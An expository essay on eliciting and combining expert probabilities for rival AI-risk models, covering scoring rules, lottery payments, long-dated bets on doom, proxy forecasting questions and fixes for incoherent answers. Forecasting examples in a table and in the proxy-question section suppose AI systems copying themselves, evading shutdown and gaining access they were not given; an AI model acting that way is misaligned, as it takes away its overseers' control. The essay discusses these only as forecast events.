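Under a scoring rule, an expert states a probability and receives a payment that depends on that probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if an honest report gives the highest expected payment. A rule can pay more for higher confidence in the right outcome and still be improper. For example, a linear rule pays q dollars if the event happens and 1 − q dollars if it doesn't, where q is the reported probability. An expert who believes the probability is 0.20 expects 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.68 dollars from reporting 0.20, but 0.80 dollars from reporting 0. Unless an expert believes the probability is exactly 0.50, reporting either 0 or 1 maximizes their expected payment under this rule.

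The quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, fixes this by squaring the error. It pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. For an expert with belief p, the expected score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p + 2pq − q².

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q). It is positive when her report q is below her belief p, so raising q increases her expected score, and negative when q is above p, so lowering q increases it. Her expected score is therefore highest at q = p.

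The same algebra shows that the incentive is weak. A false report lowers the expected score by (p − q)², so an error of 0.10 reduces it by only 0.01, or $1 if the full score is worth $100. Changing the formula doesn't help much, because Healy shows that every other proper rule with scores between 0 and 1 penalizes small errors less than the quadratic rule does for at least some beliefs. He also notes that if the form accepts only multiples of 0.05, the best report under the quadratic rule is the nearest permitted number, so an expert who believes 0.22 does best to report 0.20.

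The logarithmic rule pays ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The slope of the expected score is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is also zero only at q = p. The two rules differ most for small probabilities. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who believes 1% and reports 0.1% lowers her expected score by 0.00008, slightly less than if she believed 50% and reported 51%. Under the logarithmic rule, she loses about 70 times as much from the first error as from the second. This makes the logarithmic rule attractive when an unlikely model predicts a disaster. But if the event happens, the score falls without limit as q approaches zero, so an expert who reported 0 would owe an infinite amount, which no elicitor could collect.

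Both rules extend to several conditions, as long as exactly one of them will hold. The expert from the worked example gives A, B and C weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. The quadratic rule adds up the squared errors on all three weights and subtracts half the sum from 1. If B's condition holds, the errors are 0.35, 0.80 and 0.45, and she scores about 0.52. If C's condition holds, she scores about 0.77. The logarithmic rule uses only the weight on the condition that holds, so if B's does, her score doesn't depend on how she divided the remaining 0.80 between A and C.

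### Risk aversion and payment in lottery chances

These derivations assume that the expert wants the highest expected payment. Most people would accept a slightly lower expected payment for less risk, and under the quadratic rule they can do this by moving their reports toward 0.50.

Take an expert who believes 0.80 and whose full score is worth $100. An honest report earns her $96 if the event happens and $36 if it doesn't. A report of 0.74 earns about $93 or $45. Her average payment falls by only 36 cents, from $84 to $83.64, while the worse outcome improves by $9. Suppose that she values money by its square root, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion. She then chooses q to maximise

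0.80 × √(2q − q²) + 0.20 × √(1 − q²),

where 2q − q² is the same as 1 − (1 − q)². The maximum is at about 0.74. By symmetry, an expert who believes 0.20 reports about 0.26.

If the elicitor in the worked example asks about A, B and C separately and pays this way, the distortion from risk aversion changes the expert's reported weights from 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45 to about 0.39, 0.26 and 0.46, which add up to 1.11. If an analyst then divides each weight by the total, the mixture comes to nearly 16% instead of 14%, although the expert's beliefs are the same.

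Healy's slides describe three remedies for risk aversion. The elicitor can keep the payments very small, since people are nearly risk-neutral when only a dollar is at stake. She can measure each expert's risk aversion separately and correct the reports, which requires more questions. Or she can let the score set the expert's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount paid, as the binarized scoring rule does with the quadratic score. A score of 0.96 then gives the expert a 96% chance of the prize and a 4% chance of nothing.

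Because there are only two possible results, the expert does best by maximising her overall chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. That chance is 1 − p + 2pq − q², the same expression as before, so she again does best by reporting her actual probability. But the argument requires her to combine her uncertainty about the event with the odds of the lottery into one overall chance. If she honestly reports 0.80, she must calculate 0.80 × 96% + 0.20 × 36% = 84%, or at least behave as if she had. The list of choices between a ticket and a lottery doesn't require this, because she can consider each row separately.

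### Do the payments improve the answers?

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people behave as the theory of the binarized rule predicts. The experimenters told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had chosen a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability. It was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, and any report that differed from the stated value was false. Each student did this ten times for a chance at $8. The experimenters told all the students that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but showed only some of them how each possible report would change their chances.

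The students who saw the numbers gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. There were 60 students in the group without the numbers and about as many in the other. When the true chance was not 0.5, the rates of false reports were 52.8% with the numbers and 20.3% without them. Most of the difference came from reports that moved toward 0.5, which made up 28.3% of answers with the numbers and 5.8% without them.

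The payoffs suggest why. These are the chances of winning for reports that the red urn was chosen:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |

Someone who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 gives up 5 percentage points of her chance of winning if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely as blue, this lowers her overall chance from 84% to 83%, even though the trade looks attractive. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports only to 32.5%. In a separate test, 162 participants chose directly among such pairs of chances without stating any belief. When red had a 20% chance, about half chose a pair that was too close to even, and about a fifth erred in the other direction.

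Danz and colleagues estimated that when the true chance was 0.2 or 0.8, reports moved about 29% of the way toward 0.5 on average. A similar bias in AI experts would turn a weight of 0.20 for B into about 0.29. The distortion can also hide differences between groups. In another experiment, men rated their chance of winning a contest 15 percentage points higher than equally able women rated theirs. When participants saw the payoffs, the gap was only 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

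Healy and John Kagel got quite different results in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They gave 122 participants a list of choices, 122 the binarized rule and 63 no details of the payment. Participants working alone had to state the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar where 12 of the 20 marbles were red. With the list, 92% answered correctly, compared with 97% with the binarized rule and 92% with no details. Participants also worked in pairs and had to agree on an answer in a chat window, so Healy and Kagel could look for plans to report something other than what the pair believed. They found few such plans, though somewhat more under the binarized rule.

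A chance of 60% is close to the centre, where Danz and colleagues would also expect little distortion. But Healy and Kagel ran a further online comparison of five versions, each with about 100 American adults, and concluded that the size of the distortion depends on the interface. For example, their participants typed a number, while the Pittsburgh students set a slider. Healy and Kagel ask readers not to call their result a failed replication, because too many details differed between the studies.

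The two teams' results are harder to reconcile in theory, but in practice both support telling experts once how the payment works and that honesty is in their interest, then keeping the payoffs off the page where they answer. When Danz and colleagues described in words how the computer would settle the prize, but left out the chances attached to each report, false reports stayed at 24.5%. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the payment only in the instructions.

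Paying for accuracy may not improve people's answers. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed the research and found that unpaid answers seem to be about as good as those from complex paid methods. They blame the complexity, since people can't respond well to an incentive they don't understand, and they suspect that simple paid methods would do better than unpaid questions. Few studies had tested this. One simple method pays a prize for correctly guessing how many people out of ten will make some choice, but it doesn't suit an event like B's condition, which can happen only once. Charness and colleagues also note that people answering unpaid questions may put in little effort and answer 50%, or may shade their answers to protect their self-image.

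More recent work hasn't strengthened the case for complex payments. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon) compared the binarized rule, a random-price mechanism and unpaid questions. Participants found both paid methods harder and took longer over them. According to a summary on a research blog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than unpaid questions. The random-price mechanism also led to larger errors, but they were less systematic. Participants who were good with numbers made fewer errors under the random-price mechanism, but not under the binarized rule.

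Healy and Kagel also tested whether people need the right incentives to be honest. They paid 60 participants by a lottery version of the linear rule, under which the best report for the marble jar is 100%. About 90% of them, working alone, still reported 60%. Most people seem to answer such a question truthfully because they are asked to. But these were student volunteers with only $8 at stake, and an expert with a public position to defend has a stronger reason to distort her answer.

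The difficulty of the question mattered more than the payment. In one task, pairs saw two marbles drawn from an unknown jar and had to revise their probability, and over 93% got it wrong under every method. After a single marble, the error rates were 54% with the list, 60% with the binarized rule and 73% with no payment details. Healy suggests that thinking about the payment details may help people concentrate on harder problems. Weighing models of AI risk is hard, so the details may be worth explaining even if the money has little effect.

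### A task for busy experts

The urn comparison is probably the best choice for three to six models, with the list of choices explained once at the start. It needs the weakest assumptions about the expert, and an elicitor can explain it without algebra. None of these experiments had specialists judge questions in their own field, so this recommendation depends partly on experts being confused by the same things as students.

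Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, an online collection of templates and advice, suggests letting people type a number instead of working through the list. When there are several categories, he would ask for the probability of each and pay for one of them, picked at random. For A, B and C, the expert would read the three conditions and type, for each, the number of red balls that would make the urn as attractive as the ticket. The elicitor could then check each answer with two real choices. If the expert typed 20 for B, she should choose the ticket over an urn with 15 red balls, and an urn with 25 over the ticket. If she hesitates or reverses herself, the number needs more thought. Six models would require six numbers and twelve quick choices, compared with 42 choices if the elicitor found every number by halving the range.

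Sometimes a single choice is enough. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a belief is above or below the level at which it would change a conclusion. In the earlier policy example, a brake on automated AI research removes 20 percentage points of risk if B is right, and stricter tests remove 6 points if A is right. If the expert's weight on A is 0.35, the brake is better whenever her weight on B is above 0.105. To advise on that decision alone, an elicitor can offer her a choice between the ticket on B's condition and an urn with 11 red balls. If she takes the ticket, she should favour the brake, whether her weight on B is 0.15 or 0.30.

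## What can be bet on when a catastrophe cannot settle the bet?

In practice, no referee can settle these bets promptly. A referee can check B's condition, a tenfold speedup of AI research by the end of 2035, but the expert has to wait nine years for her $100. If she bets on the catastrophe itself and it happens, there may be nobody left to pay her.

The wait for payment can bias the expert's answer. Suppose the elicitor pays the urn's prize today but the ticket's prize at the end of 2035. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 in nine years is worth about $64 now, so an expert whose probability is 0.20 would settle on an urn with 13 red balls. The elicitor can prevent this by paying both prizes on the same date, though a distant prize still gives the expert little reason to think hard.

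Some people accept long waits anyway. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically by then, and Caplan himself decides whether it has. At 5% interest, the prize is worth about $2,000 today.

### When money is worth more in one future than in another

The value of the prize cancels out of the urn comparison only if $100 is worth as much to the expert when B's condition holds as when it doesn't. Economists call her utility state-dependent if the value of money to her depends on how the world turns out. AI could make that value vary a great deal, since an extra $100 matters less to her if automated research makes her rich and more if she loses her job to it.

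Let g be the value she puts on the $100 if B's condition holds, and h its value if the condition fails. With p as her probability, the ticket is worth p × g to her. The urn can pay out in both kinds of future, so with a chance r of winning it is worth r × [p × g + (1 − p) × h]. She is indifferent when

r = pg / [pg + (1 − p)h].

If p is 0.20 and money is worth half as much to her when B's condition holds, she settles on 11 red balls. If money is worth twice as much, she settles on 33. Asking about the opposite ticket exposes a dislike of unknown odds, but it doesn't expose this problem, because an expert who settles on 11 balls for the ticket settles on 89 for its opposite, and the two add up to 100 as they should. In 1988 the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed that this problem affects bets and scoring rules in general whenever the expert has a stake in the event. In the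 extreme case of extinction, money is worth nothing to her, so she settles on 0 red balls whatever she believes.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a real-money bet on whether US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds the break-even probability is 20%. But if a dollar is worth half as much to the bettors in such a boom, the break-even probability rises to a third for both sides. The odds alone therefore don't show whether MacAskill's side puts the chance of a boom above a fifth or above a third.

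### Prepaid bets on doom

Someone who expects the world to end can still gain from a bet if she gets the money first. In January 2017, Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world hasn't ended if any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky would therefore lose the bet even if AI killed billions of people but left some alive there.

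Let D be the probability that AI ends the world in time, and i the yearly interest rate after inflation. The bet runs for about 13 years, so it breaks even on average when

100 × (1 + i)¹³ = 200 × (1 − D).

The break-even D is 50% with no interest, about 35% at 2% interest, about 17% at 4%, and roughly zero at 5.5%, because $100 doubles in 13 years at that rate. A pessimist should take the money if her own D is above the break-even figure, and an optimist should hand it over if his is below it. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended.

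Caplan's break-even D also depends on the chance of default. At 2% interest, it falls from 35% to 28% if he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Yudkowsky won't pay even though the world survives. Yudkowsky's acceptance doesn't show that he believed any of these figures. He commented that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive.

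Others have copied the design. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, which runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 90% if AI reaches general human ability, which he expected within five years. His opponent put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. With beliefs that far apart, both men could accept almost any odds, so the bet doesn't narrow down either man's probability. Borrowing costs make it even harder to infer a probability from a bet. One participant in the discussion of the €10,000 bet could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% a year. With inflation below 4%, someone in that position would profit from accepting Caplan's 2017 terms even if she were certain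 that the world would survive.

A more basic defect of prepaid bets is that they concern only the total probability of catastrophe, so they cannot reveal how an expert weights the models. The two experts in the earlier example share a total of about 14% and would accept and refuse exactly the same bets.

### Inferring weights from questions that settle soon

An elicitor can avoid most of these problems by betting on something less final. A proxy question is one that a referee can settle soon and on which the rival models disagree. The mixture formula holds for any event, so an expert's price for a ticket on event E, as a share of the prize, should be

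P(E) = w_A × P(E | A) + w_B × P(E | B) + w_C × P(E | C).

If the elicitor knows her price and the probability that each model gives to the event, only the weights are unknown. Take two events that might happen by the end of 2028, with invented probabilities:

| Event | A | B | C | Expert's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI doubles the speed of research at a leading AI company | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
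| 2. A government orders the withdrawal of an AI system that gained access it wasn't given | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.565 |

Because the weights add up to 1, the elicitor can replace w_C with 1 − w_A − w_B. The two prices then give

0.4w_A + 0.8w_B = 0.30
0.3w_A − 0.2w_B = 0.065.

Adding four times the lower equation to the upper one gives 1.6w_A = 0.56, so A's weight is 0.35. B's weight is then 0.20 and C's is 0.45, as in the worked example. The expert never had to state a weight, or even know that the elicitor was interested in A, B and C. Finding the weights of three models takes two such questions, and each further model adds one more.

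Small errors in her prices produce larger errors in the weights. If she prices event 1 at 0.45 instead of 0.40, the weights become about 0.38, 0.25 and 0.37, and the overall probability of catastrophe rises from 14% to 16.5%. If she also underprices event 2 by 0.05, A's weight drops to 0.26, B's climbs to 0.31, and the overall probability is 18.5%. The errors grow much faster when the models give an event similar probabilities. If A, B and C gave event 2 probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.50, her price should be 0.5075. Overstating it by one percentage point, a difference few people can judge, would move A's weight from 0.35 to 0.48.

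The calculation also assumes that the list of models is complete, and the resulting weights can look sensible even when it isn't. An expert might have real weights of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.45, with the remaining 0.10 on a model missing from the list. If that model gives event 1 a probability of 0.9 and event 2 a probability of 0.5, her prices are 0.42 and 0.56. An elicitor who solves for three weights gets 0.35, 0.225 and 0.425, which look sensible. The problem is visible only when prices are more extreme. Prices of 0.40 for event 1 and 0.80 for event 2, for instance, would give B a negative weight.

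Filling in the probabilities inside the table is also difficult. Carlsmith's six premises don't yield a forecast for 2028, so somebody has to judge what A implies about each event, and experts may judge differently. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a forecaster take the structure of another person's model and fill in her own probabilities. That would at least show whether two experts disagree about the weight of a model or about what it predicts.

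### How much can near-term questions explain?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has made two serious attempts to find good proxy questions for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on one of them, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The collaboration ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 participants who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and most of the concerned participants were safety researchers. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31.

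At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave policy responses to AI as the reason, so the debate contributed little even to this small convergence. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, which suggests that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

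The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events that would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. Some of the median answers were:

| Event | Probability (concerned) | Probability (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
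|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| US growth averages 4% or more, 2023–2030 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |
| Major powers at war for a year by 2030 | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Growth above 15% in a year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.50% |

The evaluation question was the best near-term question for bringing the sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The effect may be so small because the two sides' risk estimates differ by a factor of at least 25 even when both assume that the same event has happened (see the right-hand columns of the table).

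This is a problem for inferring weights, because the method assumes that experts agree about the catastrophe once they know which model applies. These experts still disagreed about it even given what had happened by 2030. The worked example's three models also couldn't describe both groups, because every mixture of A, B and C lies between 1% and 50%, and the sceptics' figure is 0.12%. An analyst would need to add another model or let each expert supply her own output for C.

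Part of the result follows from arithmetic, because a forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to learning something that raises her forecast to 1% or more. Timing explains more of the gap. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans around 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the concerned group expected this around 2045. Questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to show which date is right. For each group, the most informative of these questions was whether people who already shared its view would change their minds.

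The institute also interviewed people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each named events that would shift their estimate of extinction risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were. The measure was the expected gain in logarithmic score from learning a question's answer, as a percentage of the gain from learning whether AI will cause extinction. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a person puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance of an event that would raise her estimate to 28%. If the event did not happen, her estimate would fall to 15.7%. On this demanding scale, a question about the event scores only about 2%.

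The best question, about large-scale deaths from AI by 2050 and a weak response to them, scored 6.3%. The best question for 2030, about AI systems shutting people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet on a large scale, scored 3.6%. No popular question from two forecasting platforms scored above 0.3%. Among questions ending by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, though there were only eight judges and the method took a lot of work. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasts.

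These studies don't rule out better proxies. The participants in the adversarial collaboration never said how they would respond if several surprising events happened together, and many of the questions were rushed. A peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), has since appeared, but most of the questions won't resolve until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much to trust people's forecasts for 2100 if they turn out to be right about 2030.

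In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which have now been settled. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they predicted. So far, a good record on proxy questions is therefore weak evidence about whose weights to trust.

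Some of the gap may arise because experts are answering different questions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one of which has a star. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the evidence guarantees only 1/6 and allows up to 4/6. Experts who give a single probability may be reporting the estimate, the lower bound or the upper bound. A bet fixes which of these they report, but its price doesn't show how much of the die they have seen.

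### Paying experts without waiting for an outcome

If no event can settle a question, an elicitor can still score each expert against what other people say. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed one such method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each one. An answer scores highly if it is more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions raise a respondent's score.

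Suppose an elicitor asks a large panel which of A, B and C is the most credible, and what share of the panel will choose each. If 30% choose B and the geometric mean of the predictions for B was 20%, everyone who chose B scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If 25% choose A and the mean prediction was 40%, those who chose A score −0.47. An expert who favours B does better by saying so, because she should treat her own opinion as a sign that the evidence favours B and that others have noticed. She will therefore expect B to be more popular than the rest of the panel predicts. To elicit weights this way, the elicitor could offer bands such as "below 0.1" and "0.1 to 0.3" as the possible answers.

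The proof assumes many respondents who expect one another to be honest, and who started from the same prior beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. Experts on AI risk fit these assumptions badly. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics started from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of species that met more intelligent ones. The best-known test of the truth serum had no such divide. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research misconduct, and promised some of them larger donations to charity for answers that the serum scored as more honest. In that group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but being told that honesty would be rewarded may have influenced respondents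 more than the scoring itself did.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, puts skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each one according to how close her forecast comes to another group's median. If she thinks the others are trying to find the truth and she cannot coordinate with them, her best guess at their answer is her best guess at the truth. On questions with answers that could be checked, forecasters paid this way did about as well as those paid by an ordinary scoring rule. The method fails when a forecaster knows that the other group disagrees with her. A concerned expert who puts the risk at 20%, but is scored against sceptics whose median she knows is 0.12%, maximises her pay by reporting 0.12%. If the elicitor scores her against other concerned experts instead, she earns most by reporting their median. Whoever picks the groups therefore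 has a large influence on the answer.

Self-resolving markets are meant to compare each forecast with one from better-informed people. In the version that Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, experts report probabilities in turn, and each sees the earlier reports. After every report, a random draw decides whether the market closes. When it closes, the final report stands in for the outcome, and most of the earlier experts earn money for moving the probability toward it. If one expert changes the price from 0.10 to 0.20 and the market closes at 0.25, she improves the expected logarithmic score from −0.65 to −0.57 and earns the difference. The last few experts get a flat fee, since nobody comes after them.

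The last person's report is treated as a fair substitute for the truth because that person has seen everyone else's information. Srinivasan and his colleagues support this with a proof, which again assumes that the experts share a prior and reason correctly from one another's reports. If they don't, nothing outside the market corrects the price. If everyone expects later experts to favour C, each can earn money by favouring C, and the market will close at a price that no evidence supports.

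For a small panel weighing A, B and C, the elicitor should probably offer real-money bets on proxy questions and ask for the weights without payment, using imagined urns. The prices experts pay for the bets then serve as a check on their weights. Weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45 imply a price of 0.40 for event 1, so an expert who states those weights but pays 0.60 for the ticket has either contradicted herself or doesn't accept the probabilities in the table. The elicitor can ask her which it is during the session.

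## How are contradictory answers turned into coherent weights?

Suppose an elicitor asks an expert about models A, B and C one at a time, and she settles on urns with 40, 25 and 50 red balls. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, but the three probabilities add up to 1.15. We assume here that exactly one of the three conditions will hold, leaving aside the chance that the right model is missing from the list, so the answers can't all be right.

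### The sure loss

An expert who treats these numbers as her probabilities will buy or sell tickets at $40, $25 and $50, where each ticket returns $100 if its model's condition holds. An opponent can sell her all three for $115. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $15 whichever condition holds. Her prices must total $100 to rule out a certain loss, because if they totaled only $85, the opponent could buy all three tickets from her and she would again lose $15.

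Even if her prices for A, B and C add up correctly, she can still be guaranteed a loss once she prices more complicated tickets. Suppose those prices are $35, $20 and $45, but she would pay $65 for a ticket that pays if either A's condition or B's holds. The opponent sells her that ticket for $65 and buys the separate tickets on A and B from her for $55. The payouts cancel in every case, so she loses $10.

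Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, describe an imaginary judge called Chris who assigns a probability of 0.95 to one event, 0 to another, and 0.60 to both happening. Real experts often make this kind of mistake, rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. People could easily make it about AI, since a detailed story in which automated research leads to a takeover can seem more plausible than the claim that a takeover will happen.

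### Dividing by the total, or moving to the nearest point

The usual repair is to divide each answer by the total, which turns 0.40, 0.25 and 0.50 into 0.348, 0.217 and 0.435. Another is to choose the coherent weights with the smallest sum of squared changes from the answers. Here that means subtracting 0.05 from each answer, which gives 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, the weights in the worked example. The mixture is 14.8% after division and 14.0% after subtraction, compared with 17% if the raw answers are used in the formula.

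Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that division also gives the coherent weights nearest to the original answers, if we measure distance by the generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios between old and new numbers. Both repairs therefore change the answers as little as possible, but by different measures of distance. Division preserves the ratios between the answers, while subtraction preserves the differences.

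The choice of method matters more when the answers are further from coherence. Pettigrew imagines a flu expert who assigns a probability of 0.5 to a pandemic in a certain year and 0.1 to no pandemic. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.83 and 0.17, while adding the same amount to both gives 0.7 and 0.3.

Each repair suits a different kind of error. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the nearest point in squared distance is the most likely set of true weights if each answer is a true weight plus random noise, with the same amount of noise on every answer. More generally, let p be the expert's answer for a model, S the total of her answers, v the variance of her error on that model (a measure of how widely it scatters), and V the sum of these variances. If the errors are independent and follow the bell curve, and no weight comes out negative, the most likely true weight is

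p − (S − 1) × v/V.

The formula subtracts part of the excess from each model's answer, in proportion to how unreliable that answer is. If the variances are equal, it subtracts the same amount from each. If each variance is proportional to the answer, the formula reduces to division, p/S. An elicitor who thought B's answer was much less reliable than the others could give it four times their variance. The weights would then be 0.375, 0.15 and 0.475, and the mixture would fall to 11.7%.

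Subtraction can reduce a small answer to zero. Suppose the expert had said 0.52, 0.03 and 0.60, which also add up to 1.15. Taking 0.05 from each would leave B at −0.02. Weights can't be negative, so the nearest coherent weights are 0.46, 0 and 0.54. Division leaves B with a weight of 0.026, and the mixture is then 6.3%, compared with 5.1% without B. Subtraction would have removed the most dangerous model from the calculation, even though the excess may have come entirely from the answers for A and C. Division, or asking the expert a further question, seems safer here.

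### Why the nearest point never scores worse

The case for the nearest point rests on its score under the quadratic rule, which is better when the sum of the squared errors is lower. For the original answers, the sums are:

| Condition that holds | Raw answers | Divided by total | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6725 | 0.6616 | 0.6650 |
| B | 0.9725 | 0.9225 | 0.9650 |
| C | 0.4725 | 0.4877 | 0.4650 |

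The nearest point scores 0.0075 better than the raw answers whichever condition holds. Division improves on the raw answers by more than that if A's or B's condition holds, but scores worse than the raw answers if C's does.

Pythagoras' theorem explains the constant gap. Any three answers can be plotted as a point in space. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coherent weights fill the flat triangle between them. The raw answers lie off this triangle, and the nearest point on it is the foot of the perpendicular from them. The squared distance from the raw answers to any corner is the squared distance from the foot to that corner plus the squared length of the perpendicular, which is 3 × 0.05², or 0.0075. If the perpendicular misses the triangle, as it does when B's answer is 0.03, the nearest point is on an edge and the gap is at least as large.

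Under any continuous proper rule that scores each event separately and adds the results, an incoherent set of answers has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome, and a coherent set has no such alternative. De Finetti first investigated this for the quadratic rule, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved the general result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. Each rule has its own measure of distance, so an alternative that scores better in every outcome under one rule may not do so under another. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to many rules that don't add up separate scores.

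It doesn't extend to the version of the logarithmic rule that scores only the weight on the condition that holds. Under that version, an answer of 0.40 for A beats 0.35 whenever A's condition holds, and the same is true of B and C, so an expert could raise her score by inflating every answer. An elicitor who pays by this rule must first require the answers to sum to 1.

The guarantee is quite weak in practice, because a saving of 0.0075 is about 1% of the penalty if A's condition holds. It also doesn't establish whether 0.20 is a sensible weight for B, since any three weights that add up to 1 avoid a sure loss.

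### Why do the answers contradict each other?

In support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge a probability by comparing the support they can think of for a hypothesis with the support for its alternative. Listing the parts of a hypothesis usually raises its support because it brings more cases to mind. In one of their experiments, people put the probability that a random death has a natural cause at 58% on average. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

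The same thing can happen when an elicitor asks about one risk model at a time. Model B is a specific story, while its alternative is only "not B". Suppose the expert has 20 units of support for B. She would have 80 for A and C if she considered them separately, but has only 60 when she lumps them together. Her answer for B is then 20/(20 + 60), or 0.25, instead of 0.20. Neglecting the alternatives inflates her answers for A and C in the same way. Asking about the opposite ticket doesn't expose the problem, because she compares the same 20 with the same 60 and answers 0.75.

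Another cause is a pull toward equal probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about K possibilities has no reason to favour one, and might give each a probability of 1/K. People who do know something tend to start from 1/K and adjust too little. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed that the wording of a question can change the starting point. When they asked how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the week, people tended to think of two possibilities and start from 1/2. When they asked how likely the week's hottest day was to be Sunday, which is the same event, people tended to think of seven days and start from 1/7, and their answers shifted accordingly.

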